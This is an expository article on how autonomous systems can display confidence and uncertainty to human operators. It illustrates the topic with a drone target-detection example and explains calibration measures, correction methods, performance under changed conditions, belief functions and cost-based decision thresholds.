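# Displaying an autonomous agent's uncertainty and confidence to human operators

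## What a confidence display is and what it is for

A confidence display shows the operator of an automated system how likely the system's output is to be correct. The system may be a decision aid, a mission planner, a self-driving car or a robot, and its output may be a label, a warning or a plan. All such systems make mistakes, so the operator has to decide each time whether to rely on the output, and the display is meant to help with that decision. The display can be a number, a word, a colour, a blurred outline or a sound.

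US soldiers who use small drones search the video by eye, often for long periods, according to *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025). The Army was then trying out software that searches an area on its own and sends back the targets it detects, but had not fielded it. Suppose such software draws a box around a shape at the edge of a wood and labels it "vehicle", and nineteen other boxes on the screen look the same. The operator can believe them all, check them all, or ignore them and search by eye.

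The display could also show a confidence figure beside each box, such as 62% beside that one. A confidence figure is the machine's estimate of how likely its output is to be correct in a given case. With these figures, the operator can leave a box marked 97% for later and send the drone back for a closer look at the one marked 62%. A unit can also adopt a rule, such as requiring a second look before anyone reports a vehicle marked below 80%. The figures don't make the software more accurate, but if they are reliable, the operator can spend limited time where the mistakes probably are. They help because they vary from case to case. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that people who get the same kind of output every time have no basis for accepting it in one case and overriding it in the next.

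### Confidence, overall reliability and explanation

Manufacturers often supply a different number, overall reliability, which is how often the machine is right across many cases. This number is the same for every case. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, give the example of an agent that scored 99% in testing. The score does not help a supervisor work out whether the present case is the one in a hundred that the agent gets wrong, or whether it resembles the test cases. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, attribute part of operators' trouble with decision aids to knowing only the overall figure while having to decide case by case.

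Knowing the agent's overall reliability still helps operators judge how much to rely on its confidence figure. In the experiment reported in *Why not both?* (2023), participants who saw only per-case confidence gave trust ratings 6.3% higher when that confidence was high. Participants who also saw the model's general error rates showed no such increase, probably because the error rates reminded them that the model can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

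An explanation gives the machine's grounds for its answer rather than a probability. The grounds might be that the shape has wheels and a warm engine, which the operator can weigh against the picture. A good explanation does not guarantee a good answer. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a system can pair a correct prediction with an incorrect explanation, or the reverse.

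Researchers use these words inconsistently. Cancro and colleagues found one paper that used "confidence" for past performance and another that used it for how closely the current case matched the training data. Two studies of "confidence" may therefore have tested different things.

### Where a machine's uncertainty comes from

Some uncertainty comes from the raw data. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, in *Automation Transparency*, list noisy, late, missing and contradictory sensor readings; fog, for example, scatters the laser pulses that an automated car uses to measure distance. The model adds more uncertainty because it simplifies, fills gaps, contains errors and has to assign an unclear result to a category such as "vehicle". In the drone case, the haze, the trees that hide half the shape and the small number of vehicles under netting in the model's training data may all have affected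 the 62% figure. A mission planner also faces uncertainty about the future, because whether the vehicle will still be there in ten minutes depends on a driver who may not have decided yet.

Researchers also sort uncertainty by whether more data would reduce it. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives the usual definitions. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that more data cannot reduce, given the kind of model in use. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about the model or where it applies, which more data or better modelling can in principle reduce. If a blurred patch of pixels fits a lorry and a shed equally well, another million training images will not settle which it is. More images might help if the model is unsure only because it has seen too few lorries of that type.

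Whether uncertainty counts as irreducible depends on what one is willing to change. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that "irreducible" uncertainty can shrink when someone measures additional features, which for the drone could mean adding a thermal camera. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) warns that practitioners who label an uncertainty "aleatoric" may stop looking for data that would remove it.

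Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that the standard definition of epistemic uncertainty conflicts with the standard way of measuring it. The measure rests on a sum. Write Y for the answer, D for the training data and J for a hidden fact about the world. Then, averaged over possible datasets,

H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D).

The left side is the total uncertainty about the answer. The term H(Y | J, D) is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew J, and counts as aleatoric. The term I(J; Y | D) is the information J would add about the answer, and counts as epistemic. In Young's example, J is a coin flip, 0 or 1. All the training data come from one region, where the labels are random and unrelated to J. The question is about a second region, where the label equals J. All of the uncertainty, one bit, is then epistemic. More training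 data from the first region would not reduce it, but a single observation from the second would remove it.

There is therefore a third kind of uncertainty, which only data from a different setting can reduce. A detector trained on summer footage may learn nothing about winter camouflage from more summer footage, but a great deal from one flight over snow. Young also showed that disagreement among separately trained networks, a common estimate of epistemic uncertainty, can fall to zero under some training regimes while the real uncertainty stays the same. A display based on that estimate could show no uncertainty about the snow scene.

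The operator would like to know which kind of uncertainty produced the 62%, because the remedies differ. A lower pass may fix a blurred image, but it won't help if the model was never trained on that type of vehicle. In that case the operator needs a person to check the image, or another source of information. Cancro and colleagues go as far as saying that a high confidence figure is useless when the input probably lies outside the training distribution.

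### Trust and reliance

Most of the vocabulary for the human side comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether the operator accepts, checks or overrides the machine's output. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an aid but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or the benefit does not justify the effort. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted their human instructors more than AI but relied more on the AI.

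Overreliance means accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. Appropriate reliance avoids both errors. Lee and See give real examples of each error. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

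For trust to support that, Lee and See say it needs calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is agreement between a person's trust and the machine's capability. An operator who expects a detector to be right nine times in ten has calibrated trust if it is right that often, and overtrusts it if the true rate is six in ten. (Score calibration is a separate property of the machine, the agreement between its confidence figures and observed frequencies.) Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If the detector is right 95% of the time over desert and 55% of the time over woodland, but the operator trusts it only slightly less over woodland, resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. For example, an operator might trust the detector to find vehicles but not to tell a tank from a lorry, or trust it less while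 there is haze.

This helps to explain why an overall reliability figure is not enough. At best, that one fixed number sets operators' general level of trust correctly. A confidence figure is meant to help them tell the agent's more reliable outputs from its less reliable ones, and adjust their trust as its reliability changes.

### The chain designers assume

Designers of most confidence displays expect the same sequence: the machine produces an accurate figure, the operator reads it correctly, trust rises or falls to match, attention moves to where it is needed, and the decision improves. Kunze and colleagues drew up a version of this sequence for driving and tested it on 34 people in a simulator. Some saw a display of the system's uncertainty, which rose as fog thickened. Trust fell with visibility only in that group. Those drivers also watched the road more as the fog thickened, and drove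 more safely when they had to resume control.

A confidence display can fail at any step. An inaccurate figure undermines every step after it, and people can misread even an accurate one. In a deception-detection task described in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), stating the machine's overall accuracy raised people's trust in its predictions even when the stated accuracy was 50%. Explaining the percentage as a frequency almost removed the effect.

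Displaying confidence sometimes changes trust as designers hope. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that people followed an AI more often when they could see that its confidence was above 80%. But more detail does not reliably make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants agreed with a language model more when its uncertainty was marked on each small piece of text, and did less fact-checking of their own when it was marked at a coarser level. Checking less may be sensible if the marks are accurate, but if they are not, people skip the check that would have caught the error.

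An uncertainty display can also draw attention away from where it is needed. In a study by Kunze and colleagues, drivers spent about 12% of their time before taking over control looking at the display, and they reported more effort than drivers without one. Raees and Papangelis list showing AI uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on whether people relied on AI appropriately in their final decisions, though they cite only one study for this.

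### What counts as success

The automation became less dependable in the fog, and the display was meant to lower drivers' trust accordingly. A designer who read the fall in trust ratings as a failure would be mistaken. A lower rating does harm only if it leads people to reject correct outputs.

Counting correct decisions is better, but it can mislead too. Imagine a detector that marks 100 boxes, 80 of them rightly, and an operator who tries two displays:

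| | Right boxes accepted (of 80) | Wrong boxes rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| Display A | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| Display B | 60 | 14 | 74 |

Both displays add twelve correct decisions. Display A only makes the operator more compliant, accepting 90% of the boxes whether they are right or wrong, while display B helps the operator distinguish right boxes from wrong ones. If the detector were right only half the time and the acceptance rates stayed the same, display A would yield 50 correct decisions in 100, no better than having no display, and display B would yield about 72. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) draws the same distinction in theoretical comparisons of people with AI advice. General readiness to take advice helps when the AI is much better than the person and hurts when it is worse, whereas greater ability to tell good advice from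 bad raises accuracy.

Mishra and colleagues saw something close to display A in an experiment with 240 people who judged used-car prices. An AI combined an assessment from photographs with one from written specifications, and some participants could see both. When the two assessments agreed, these participants followed the AI more, whether or not it was right. When the assessments disagreed, the participants' behaviour did not change. The researchers had deliberately made agreement uninformative by keeping the AI 75% accurate either way. The result therefore shows that people readily take a reassuring cue as proof, but not that they would fail to use an informative one.

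Some studies ask people for their own answer before showing them the machine's. Without that first answer, an operator who had spotted a lorry without the machine's help would be counted as having relied on it well. With both answers, researchers can look at the cases where they differ and count how often people switch to correct advice, and how often they keep a correct answer when the advice is wrong.

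Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users follow the AI, although the two concepts are different. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) similarly criticizes many studies for recording trust as a single overall self-report, although calibration is a relation between trust and what the system can do. This matters to anyone trying to fix a display, because an operator who wrongly trusts a box and one who rightly doubts it but has no time to check will both let it through, and researchers who only count agreement cannot distinguish the two cases.

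Benk and Sokol also doubt that trust calibration suits every decision. Their example is a hiker who follows correct advice about which path is shorter, gets caught in a storm without shelter and is hurt. The advice deserved trust, but that is little help in judging whether taking the path was a good decision. This objection is weaker for the box on the drone feed, since a vehicle is either there or not, and someone can go and look. It is stronger for a planner that gives a mission a 62% chance of success, because the outcome depends on an opponent's choices and the commander may change the goal halfway through.

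## How machines produce confidence figures and how accurate these are

Different kinds of machine use different methods to calculate the percentage beside a box on the drone feed. Each method gives the probability of a different event, so what the percentage means depends on the method.

### Where the figures come from

A classifier assigns an input, such as a patch of an image, to one of a fixed list of classes. In a neural network, the last layer outputs one raw number, the logit, for each class. For example, if the classes are vehicle, shed and boulder, the shape at the edge of the wood might get logits of 2.0, 1.1 and 0.4. The softmax function raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which gives 7.39, 3.00 and 1.49, and divides each result by their sum to get shares of 62%, 25% and 13%. The classifier outputs the class with the largest share, "vehicle", with 62% as the confidence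 figure. This figure is meant to be the probability that the label is right, assuming the shape is a vehicle, a shed or a boulder, because the three shares would add up to 100% even if the shape were a tent.

An object detector both locates and classifies objects. It proposes many boxes, gives each a score for each class, and discards those that score below a threshold, so the operator sees only the rest. Reading a score as a probability requires a rule for what counts as a correct box. Usually, a box is correct if its intersection over union with a box drawn by a person is at least 0.5. This ratio is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Under that rule, a "vehicle" score of 62% means a 62% chance that a person would have drawn a "vehicle" box overlapping the machine's box by at least that much.

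Small position errors are more likely to fail the overlap rule when the target is small. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied people in infrared drone footage, some of whom fill only about 4 by 12 pixels. If the machine's box for a person that size is off by two pixels sideways and one pixel vertically, the overlap ratio drops to 0.30 and the detection counts as wrong, although the box sits on the person. The same error on a box of 32 by 96 pixels leaves a ratio of about 0.87. Of the boxes that failed the overlap rule and had no other person to match, 83.8% passed a rule based on how far apart the two boxes were in position and size. Zhang and Su also trained detectors with a penalty for scores that did not match correctness. With the overlap rule, the penalty made calibration worse than no penalty, because it lowered the scores of good boxes. Training with the distance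 rule gave lower calibration errors than training with the overlap rule, at least when both were judged by distance. An operator who wants to know whether anyone is there needs the distance rule, but a system that has to measure the target's outline may need the overlap rule.

Confidence figures can also come from an ensemble, a group of networks that engineers train separately on the same data from different random starting points. If five networks give "vehicle" 90%, 80%, 70%, 40% and 30%, their average of 62% is an ordinary confidence figure for the label. The average would be the same if all five had given 62%, but the disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. The spread is not itself a probability, so testers have to measure how often outputs with a given spread are wrong. Young's result that disagreement can vanish while uncertainty remains also applies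 here. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that needs less computation, runs one network several times with random parts switched off and compares the outputs.

A tracking filter estimates the position and speed of a moving object from a series of noisy measurements. The best-known kind, the Kalman filter, repeatedly predicts the object's new position from the last estimate and widens the margin of error, since the object may have turned or braked. It then averages the prediction with a new measurement, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller error. If the prediction has a standard error of 10 metres and the measurement has one of 5, the variances are 100 and 25. The combined variance is 100 × 25 / (100 + 25) = 20, so the new standard error is about 4.5 metres. For several dimensions, the filter keeps an error covariance table, which records these variances and how the errors vary together.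 A display can draw this as an ellipse around the track.

In two dimensions, the ellipse has a 39% chance of containing the object's true position if it is drawn at one standard error, and an 86% chance if it is drawn at two. These percentages hold only if the designers chose the right noise levels and all the measurements came from the same object. In the standard filter, the covariance depends on the assumed noise levels and not on the measured positions, so an unexpected turn does not widen the ellipse. Even a small ellipse does not show what the object is.

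A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a softmax function gives every token in the model's vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability that the model would produce exactly that wording. If the three words of "armoured personnel carrier" have probabilities of 0.70, 0.95 and 0.98, the product is 0.65. Some of the remaining 0.35 may belong to "APC", which means the same thing, so 0.65 is not the probability that the answer is true. A user can also ask the model how sure it is. A reply of "90%" is meant to be the probability that the answer is right, but the model generates this reply in the same way as any other text, and only testing can show whether the answers it rates at 90% are right nine times in ten.

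### How to measure accuracy

Score calibration means that of the cases marked 80%, 80% are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p,

where Ŷ is the machine's label, Y the true one and P̂ the confidence figure. To check it, testers take outputs whose true answers they know, sort them into bins by confidence figure, and compare the average figure in each bin with the share that is correct. A plot of the share correct against the figure is a reliability diagram. The points of a well-calibrated machine lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence.

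Expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. Suppose a detector assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 50 boxes, of which 40 are correct, and 0.6 to another 50, of which 25 are correct. The gaps are 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Each bin holds half the cases, so the expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10.

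A confidence figure can have a low calibration error and still not help the operator find mistakes. A detector that is right on 75 boxes in 100 and marks every box 75% has an expected calibration error of zero, but the operator can't tell which 25 boxes to check. Suppose a second detector marks 50 boxes at 90%, with 45 correct, and 50 at 60%, with 30 correct. It is also right 75 times and perfectly calibrated, but 20 of its 25 mistakes are in the 60% group, so the operator can look for them there. The second detector's figures have some discrimination, meaning that they help separate correct outputs from wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of correct outputs accepted against the share of wrong outputs accepted as the confidence threshold changes. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher figure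 than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A constant figure scores 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1.

The Brier score covers both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence figure and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The constant 75% scores 0.1875, and the detector with two groups scores 0.165. The miscalibrated detector, whose figures of 0.9 and 0.6 should have been 0.8 and 0.5, scores 0.215. Correcting its figures would remove only the 0.01 that comes from miscalibration. The rest depends on how often the detector is wrong and how well its figures separate correct outputs from wrong ones.

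The constant 75% is an extreme case of a wider problem, which is that a confidence figure can be calibrated overall but wrong for particular kinds of case. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration relative to a way of grouping cases. A predictor is calibrated for a grouping if the probability it gives each case equals the average frequency in that case's group. If all cases are in one group, the predictor only has to state the overall frequency. The requirement gets stricter as the groups get finer, until each case is its own group and the predictor has to match the true probability every time. For example, boxes marked 80% could be right 95% of the time over desert and 65% over woodland. If half of them come from each, the figure is calibrated for the whole set but too low for desert and too high for woodland.

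Confidence figures can also look more accurate than they are when the test set is easy. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) reports tests of drone detectors that use ordinary and infrared cameras. The expected calibration error was 0.057 for the two cameras combined and 0.082 for infrared alone. But most of the test frames contained a drone, and a model that is confidently right most of the time will look calibrated on such a set. At confidences around 0.55, the infrared detector was overconfident and the combined one underconfident, which the low average errors did not show.

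### Correcting the figures

Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. Guo and colleagues showed this by comparing LeNet, a small early network, with ResNet-110, a much deeper one, on a set of photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was far above its accuracy. This is likely because training rewards a network for giving the true class a high probability. Once a large network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can still improve its training score by raising its confidence. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities were getting worse.

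Guo and colleagues also found that a simple correction, temperature scaling, worked best on most of their image tests. It divides every logit by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax. Engineers choose T so that the probabilities fit a set of labelled cases that the network did not train on. A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer to equal.

With two classes, a confidence of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. Dividing the logits by 2 takes the square root of the odds, giving about 4.36 to 1, or a confidence of 4.36 / 5.36, about 0.81. In the same way, 0.80 becomes 0.67 and 0.60 becomes 0.55. For the deep network on the 100-class photographs, temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. It left every label unchanged, because the largest logit stays the largest after the division.

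The order of the three figures did not change either. With two classes, scaling always preserves the order, so the AUROC stays the same and an operator who checks the lowest figures first will check the same boxes in the same order. With three or more classes, some cases can swap places. At temperature 2, the highest share in a case with 60%, 20% and 20% drops to 46%, while the highest share in a case with 58%, 42% and almost 0% drops only to 54%. But T is the same for all cases and holds no information about which of them are wrong, so the method cannot pick out the mistakes and move them to the bottom.

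Other corrections are more flexible, but they need more data. Platt scaling multiplies the logits by a factor and adds a constant. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, replacing each raw score with how often predictions with similar scores were correct. On MSTAR, a set of radar images of military vehicles, *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that isotonic regression and a related method barely improved the confidence figures or made them worse.

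### When conditions change

All these corrections assume that future cases will resemble those used to fit them. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when this assumption fails. They trained classifiers on standard sets of photographs and distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion grew, whichever method produced the figures. Temperature scaling worked well for slight distortions and much less well for strong ones. When the data shifted in a separate test on predicting clicks on advertisements, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no correction. Ensembles performed best on most measures, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

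Research on object detectors since then partly confirms this. Beemelmanns and Nekrasov's team, whose study appeared in 2026, used two detectors that draw three-dimensional boxes around road users, one working from cameras and one from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, corrected the scores on clean data and then tested them on data with ten kinds of corruption. These are the average gaps between confidence and the share of correct boxes, in percentage points:

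| Correction | Camera, clean | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, clean | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| One temperature for all classes | 7.9 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 15.8 |
| Isotonic regression for each class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| The same, adjusted for unfamiliar inputs | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Correcting each class separately helped most. A single correction for all classes mostly suits the frequent ones and can leave rare ones badly off. Corruption still more than doubled the error that remained after class-by-class correction. The last row uses a measure of how closely the detector's internal description of an object resembles those of correctly detected training objects. This measure made little difference here, but it lowered the error from 5.1 to 3.6 points when the researchers fitted the camera detector's corrections in Boston and tested them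 in Singapore.

Ensembles, the best method in the 2019 tests, did poorly on these detectors. An ensemble of six networks had about the same calibration error as a single uncorrected network, and was less accurate. The networks rarely draw exactly the same boxes, so a program has to decide which boxes mark the same object before averaging them. In crowded scenes, it merged neighbouring objects such as traffic cones. A method that works well for labelling whole images may therefore not work well for detection.

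A detector can be well calibrated in bad weather and still detect objects poorly. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes earlier work in which isotonic regression improved the calibration of detectors on foggy street scenes, although fog still made them worse at locating objects. It also describes a study in which a detector in unfamiliar conditions erred mainly by missing objects. A missed pedestrian has no bounding box, so correcting the scores of the other boxes does not reveal that pedestrian.

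Discrimination can fall as well, and recalibration cannot restore it. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) tested a network that predicts from camera images whether a system will remain safe. The AUROC of its predictions was 0.944 in familiar conditions, 0.774 with blurred images and 0.676 in the dark. The network's own confidence was close to chance at telling altered images from familiar ones, with an average AUROC of at most 0.543. A confidence figure may therefore give no warning that conditions have changed. A separate check for unusual inputs did much better in the same tests.

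Evidence from aerial and satellite images supports the same conclusion. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) found that competing methods for labelling satellite images tended to be overconfident where clouds covered the ground. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in new settings, notes that miscalibration can vary with the object's class and size and with the region of the image. It also notes that miscalibration is hard to correct without labelled examples from the new setting, which a unit lacks when it first arrives.

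For radar, most of the evidence concerns accuracy, and it suggests that good scores on the usual test deserve little weight. For more than 25 years, researchers have judged radar target recognition mainly on MSTAR, a dataset covering ten military vehicles. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) cites work in which networks trained only on the background around the vehicles still beat chance. A network could therefore be confident and correct in the test because it recognizes the field where a tank stood, and do worse when the tank moves. Milligan (2026), in *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, calls such tests artificially easy. In preliminary experiments on a newer dataset, rotating a target or moving it off centre made results substantially worse. Training on simulated images does not solve the problem, because *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR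 Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that the resulting networks do not generalize well to real measurements.

### Language models

A question is unfamiliar to a language model if its subject was outside the set used to check the model's confidence. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) trained Llama3-8B further on one set of questions and measured its calibration on three other sets. The paper's own training method kept calibration errors low on the new questions. Llama3-8B is a small and old model by late 2026, so the result is better evidence that the method works than of how current models behave.

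*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) examined stated confidence at live quiz tournaments, where 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI agents. When the humans and the AI gave different answers, which is when an operator most needs a confidence figure, the agents' confidence was hardly better than chance at showing which answer was right. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the answer was Christ. Asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, another answered carbon with 93% confidence, while a different agent correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. However, the question writers wrote the questions to be hard for AI, and the agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since surpassed.

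A related measure for current models is how often they guess when they do not know the answer. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions in a test called AA-Omniscience and lets them decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it does not answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

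These differences matter to anyone who takes an answer as a sign that the model knows. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One guesses on 59% of the other 40 and so gives about 24 wrong answers, which is 29% of all its answers. The other guesses on 4% of them and gives about two wrong answers, or 3%. The firm's measure differs from calibration error, because a model that guesses often could still attach a low and accurate confidence figure to each guess, and one that rarely guesses could be overconfident when it does.

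### What a score cannot register

A classifier can only choose among the classes on its list. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) explains that a detector may give an object of an unknown type a familiar label with a score above the threshold, or may ignore the object. Lowering confidence through temperature scaling or raising the threshold does not solve this, because some unknown objects score as high as known ones. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) deals with the hardest cases, unknown objects that closely resemble a known class. For example, a classifier might label a new model of lorry as the old model with 95% confidence because the old model is the closest match on its list.

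An enemy can exploit the same weakness deliberately. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that adversarial images, which someone has altered to mislead a network, can receive high confidence although they belong to no known class. Physical decoys can also mislead a detector without anyone altering the image. Suppose a detector marks 100 boxes at 90%, and 90 of them contain real vehicles. The enemy then puts out 60 inflatable vehicles that look the same to the camera, and the detector marks these at 90% too. Only 90 of the 160 boxes, or 56%, now contain real vehicles. The detector sees each object as well as before, but its 90% figure is far too high because the tests behind it contained no decoys. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists resistance to adversarial changes and electronic jamming among the requirements for radar systems.

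*Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that detectors do not explicitly estimate uncertainty for areas outside the boxes they draw. An operator who sees three vehicles boxed at 95% confidence each, and no boxes in the woodland around them, therefore has no estimate of how likely it is that the woodland hides a fourth.

The operator may have information that the machine lacks, such as a radio message that a friendly convoy is due on that road. The message changes what the box probably is but not its score, and recalibrating on camera images cannot make the score account for it. Nalisnick and colleagues studied systems that decide whether a person or a model should handle each case. Such a system needs to know where each is more accurate, and they showed that it cannot fully learn this when the person relies on information it does not observe.

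### Separating ignorance from probability

A figure of 50% can mean that good evidence points equally to two possibilities, or that there is hardly any evidence. Belief functions distinguish these cases. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (Farrell, 2022) applies them to working out what an object on the battlefield is before anyone decides to engage it. The method distributes a total belief mass of 1 over single possibilities and sets of possibilities. If a sensor shows only that an object is either hostile or civilian, all the mass goes on the set "hostile or civilian", without specifying how it divides between the two. Mass can also go on the empty set, which stands for "none of the listed possibilities".

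Farrell's example has two tracks that cross. Call the possible types hostile and civilian. Before the crossing, the evidence puts 0.9 on hostile and 0.1 on civilian for one track, and the reverse for the other. Afterwards the system cannot tell which track is which. Marking both as unknown would throw away what it had learned, and leaving the old labels in place would give each track an even chance of carrying the wrong one. Farrell instead combines the two sets of evidence with a rule for "one or the other". Each product of masses goes to the union of the possibilities involved:

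- hostile: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
- civilian: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
- hostile or civilian: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Both tracks now carry these masses. For a decision, the method splits the 0.82 equally, which gives 0.09 + 0.41 = 0.50 for each type. An ordinary confidence figure would show only the 50%. The 0.82 also shows that most of this 50% comes from not knowing which track is which, so a new observation would be worth getting. If later evidence on one track again puts 0.1 on hostile and 0.9 on civilian, combining it with the masses above brings that track back to 90% civilian. The system can then infer that the other track is probably hostile.

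The method also determines how precise the reported label should be. If the evidence is spread over three kinds of warship, it can report "warship" instead of listing all three, as long as this does not lose too much detail. A single broad label is easier to read in a hurry, and the approach resembles methods that show the operator a set of possible labels.

Farrell argues for the empty set with a puzzle about two doctors. One gives a patient a 99% chance of migraine and 1% of stroke; the other gives 99% for allergies and 1% for stroke. The usual rules for combining evidence make stroke certain, because it is the only diagnosis that neither doctor ruled out. The belief-function rule puts 99.99% on "something else". But if each doctor had given the other's favourite diagnosis a 0.1% chance instead of zero, ordinary probability would put stroke at about 5%. A system that uses probabilities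 can avoid the absurd result by never assigning zero and by adding an "other" class, though its designers then have to choose numbers for both.

Belief functions let a system report its ignorance separately, but they do not make that measure accurate. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) tested a drone detector that outputs its lack of evidence as a number. That number averaged 0.44 on correct detections and 0.45 on false alarms, so it hardly distinguished them. The test contained only six false alarms, too few to be conclusive. The other drone-detection study found that its combined uncertainty figure was well calibrated but not the best available sign of failure. Testers still have to check whether a system makes more mistakes when it reports more ignorance.

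### Conditions for showing a figure

Before a confidence figure appears on a display, its makers should be able to state which event's probability it gives and what counted as correct in the tests. They should then test it on data that match the conditions of use, with the same sensor, altitude, terrain, weather and mix of objects, including decoys if the enemy is likely to use them. The tests should measure discrimination as well as calibration, since a figure that never varies can pass a test of calibration alone, and they should count the objects that the machine missed.

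Accuracy needs to be measured separately for each class and condition, because errors in one can cancel errors in another when results are combined. If 40 of the 50 boxes in one range of confidence figures are correct, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 91%. Narrowing that to three points either way takes about 700 labelled boxes for each combination of range, class and condition. Few makers will have that many for a rare vehicle in snow. In such cases it is better to show a coarser label, or no figure, than a precise percentage based on other vehicles in other weather.

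Test results also go out of date. A new version of the model, a different camera, a changed threshold or a move to another region can each alter how often the boxes marked 80% are right, so each change requires a new test. Between tests, a unit can compare the figures with what it later learns about the objects. This check should include some boxes with high figures, because operators mostly follow up the doubtful ones, and a record of only those would not show whether the boxes marked 97% were still right 97% of the time.

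## How a confidence figure should change a decision

Even if the confidence figures on a drone feed are well calibrated, the decision to report a possible enemy vehicle marked 62% depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A false alarm might send a patrol to an empty field, and a miss might let an enemy vehicle reach the road.

### The threshold for acting

Write p for the probability that the box contains a vehicle, C_FA for the cost of a false alarm and C_miss for the cost of a miss. Reporting the box is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. Ignoring the box has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Reporting is cheaper when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_FA, which rearranges to

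p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the operator should report the box marked 62%. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.9. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1, and the operator should report many boxes that are probably empty. The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other, so a unit does not have to put a figure on the harm from either one alone.

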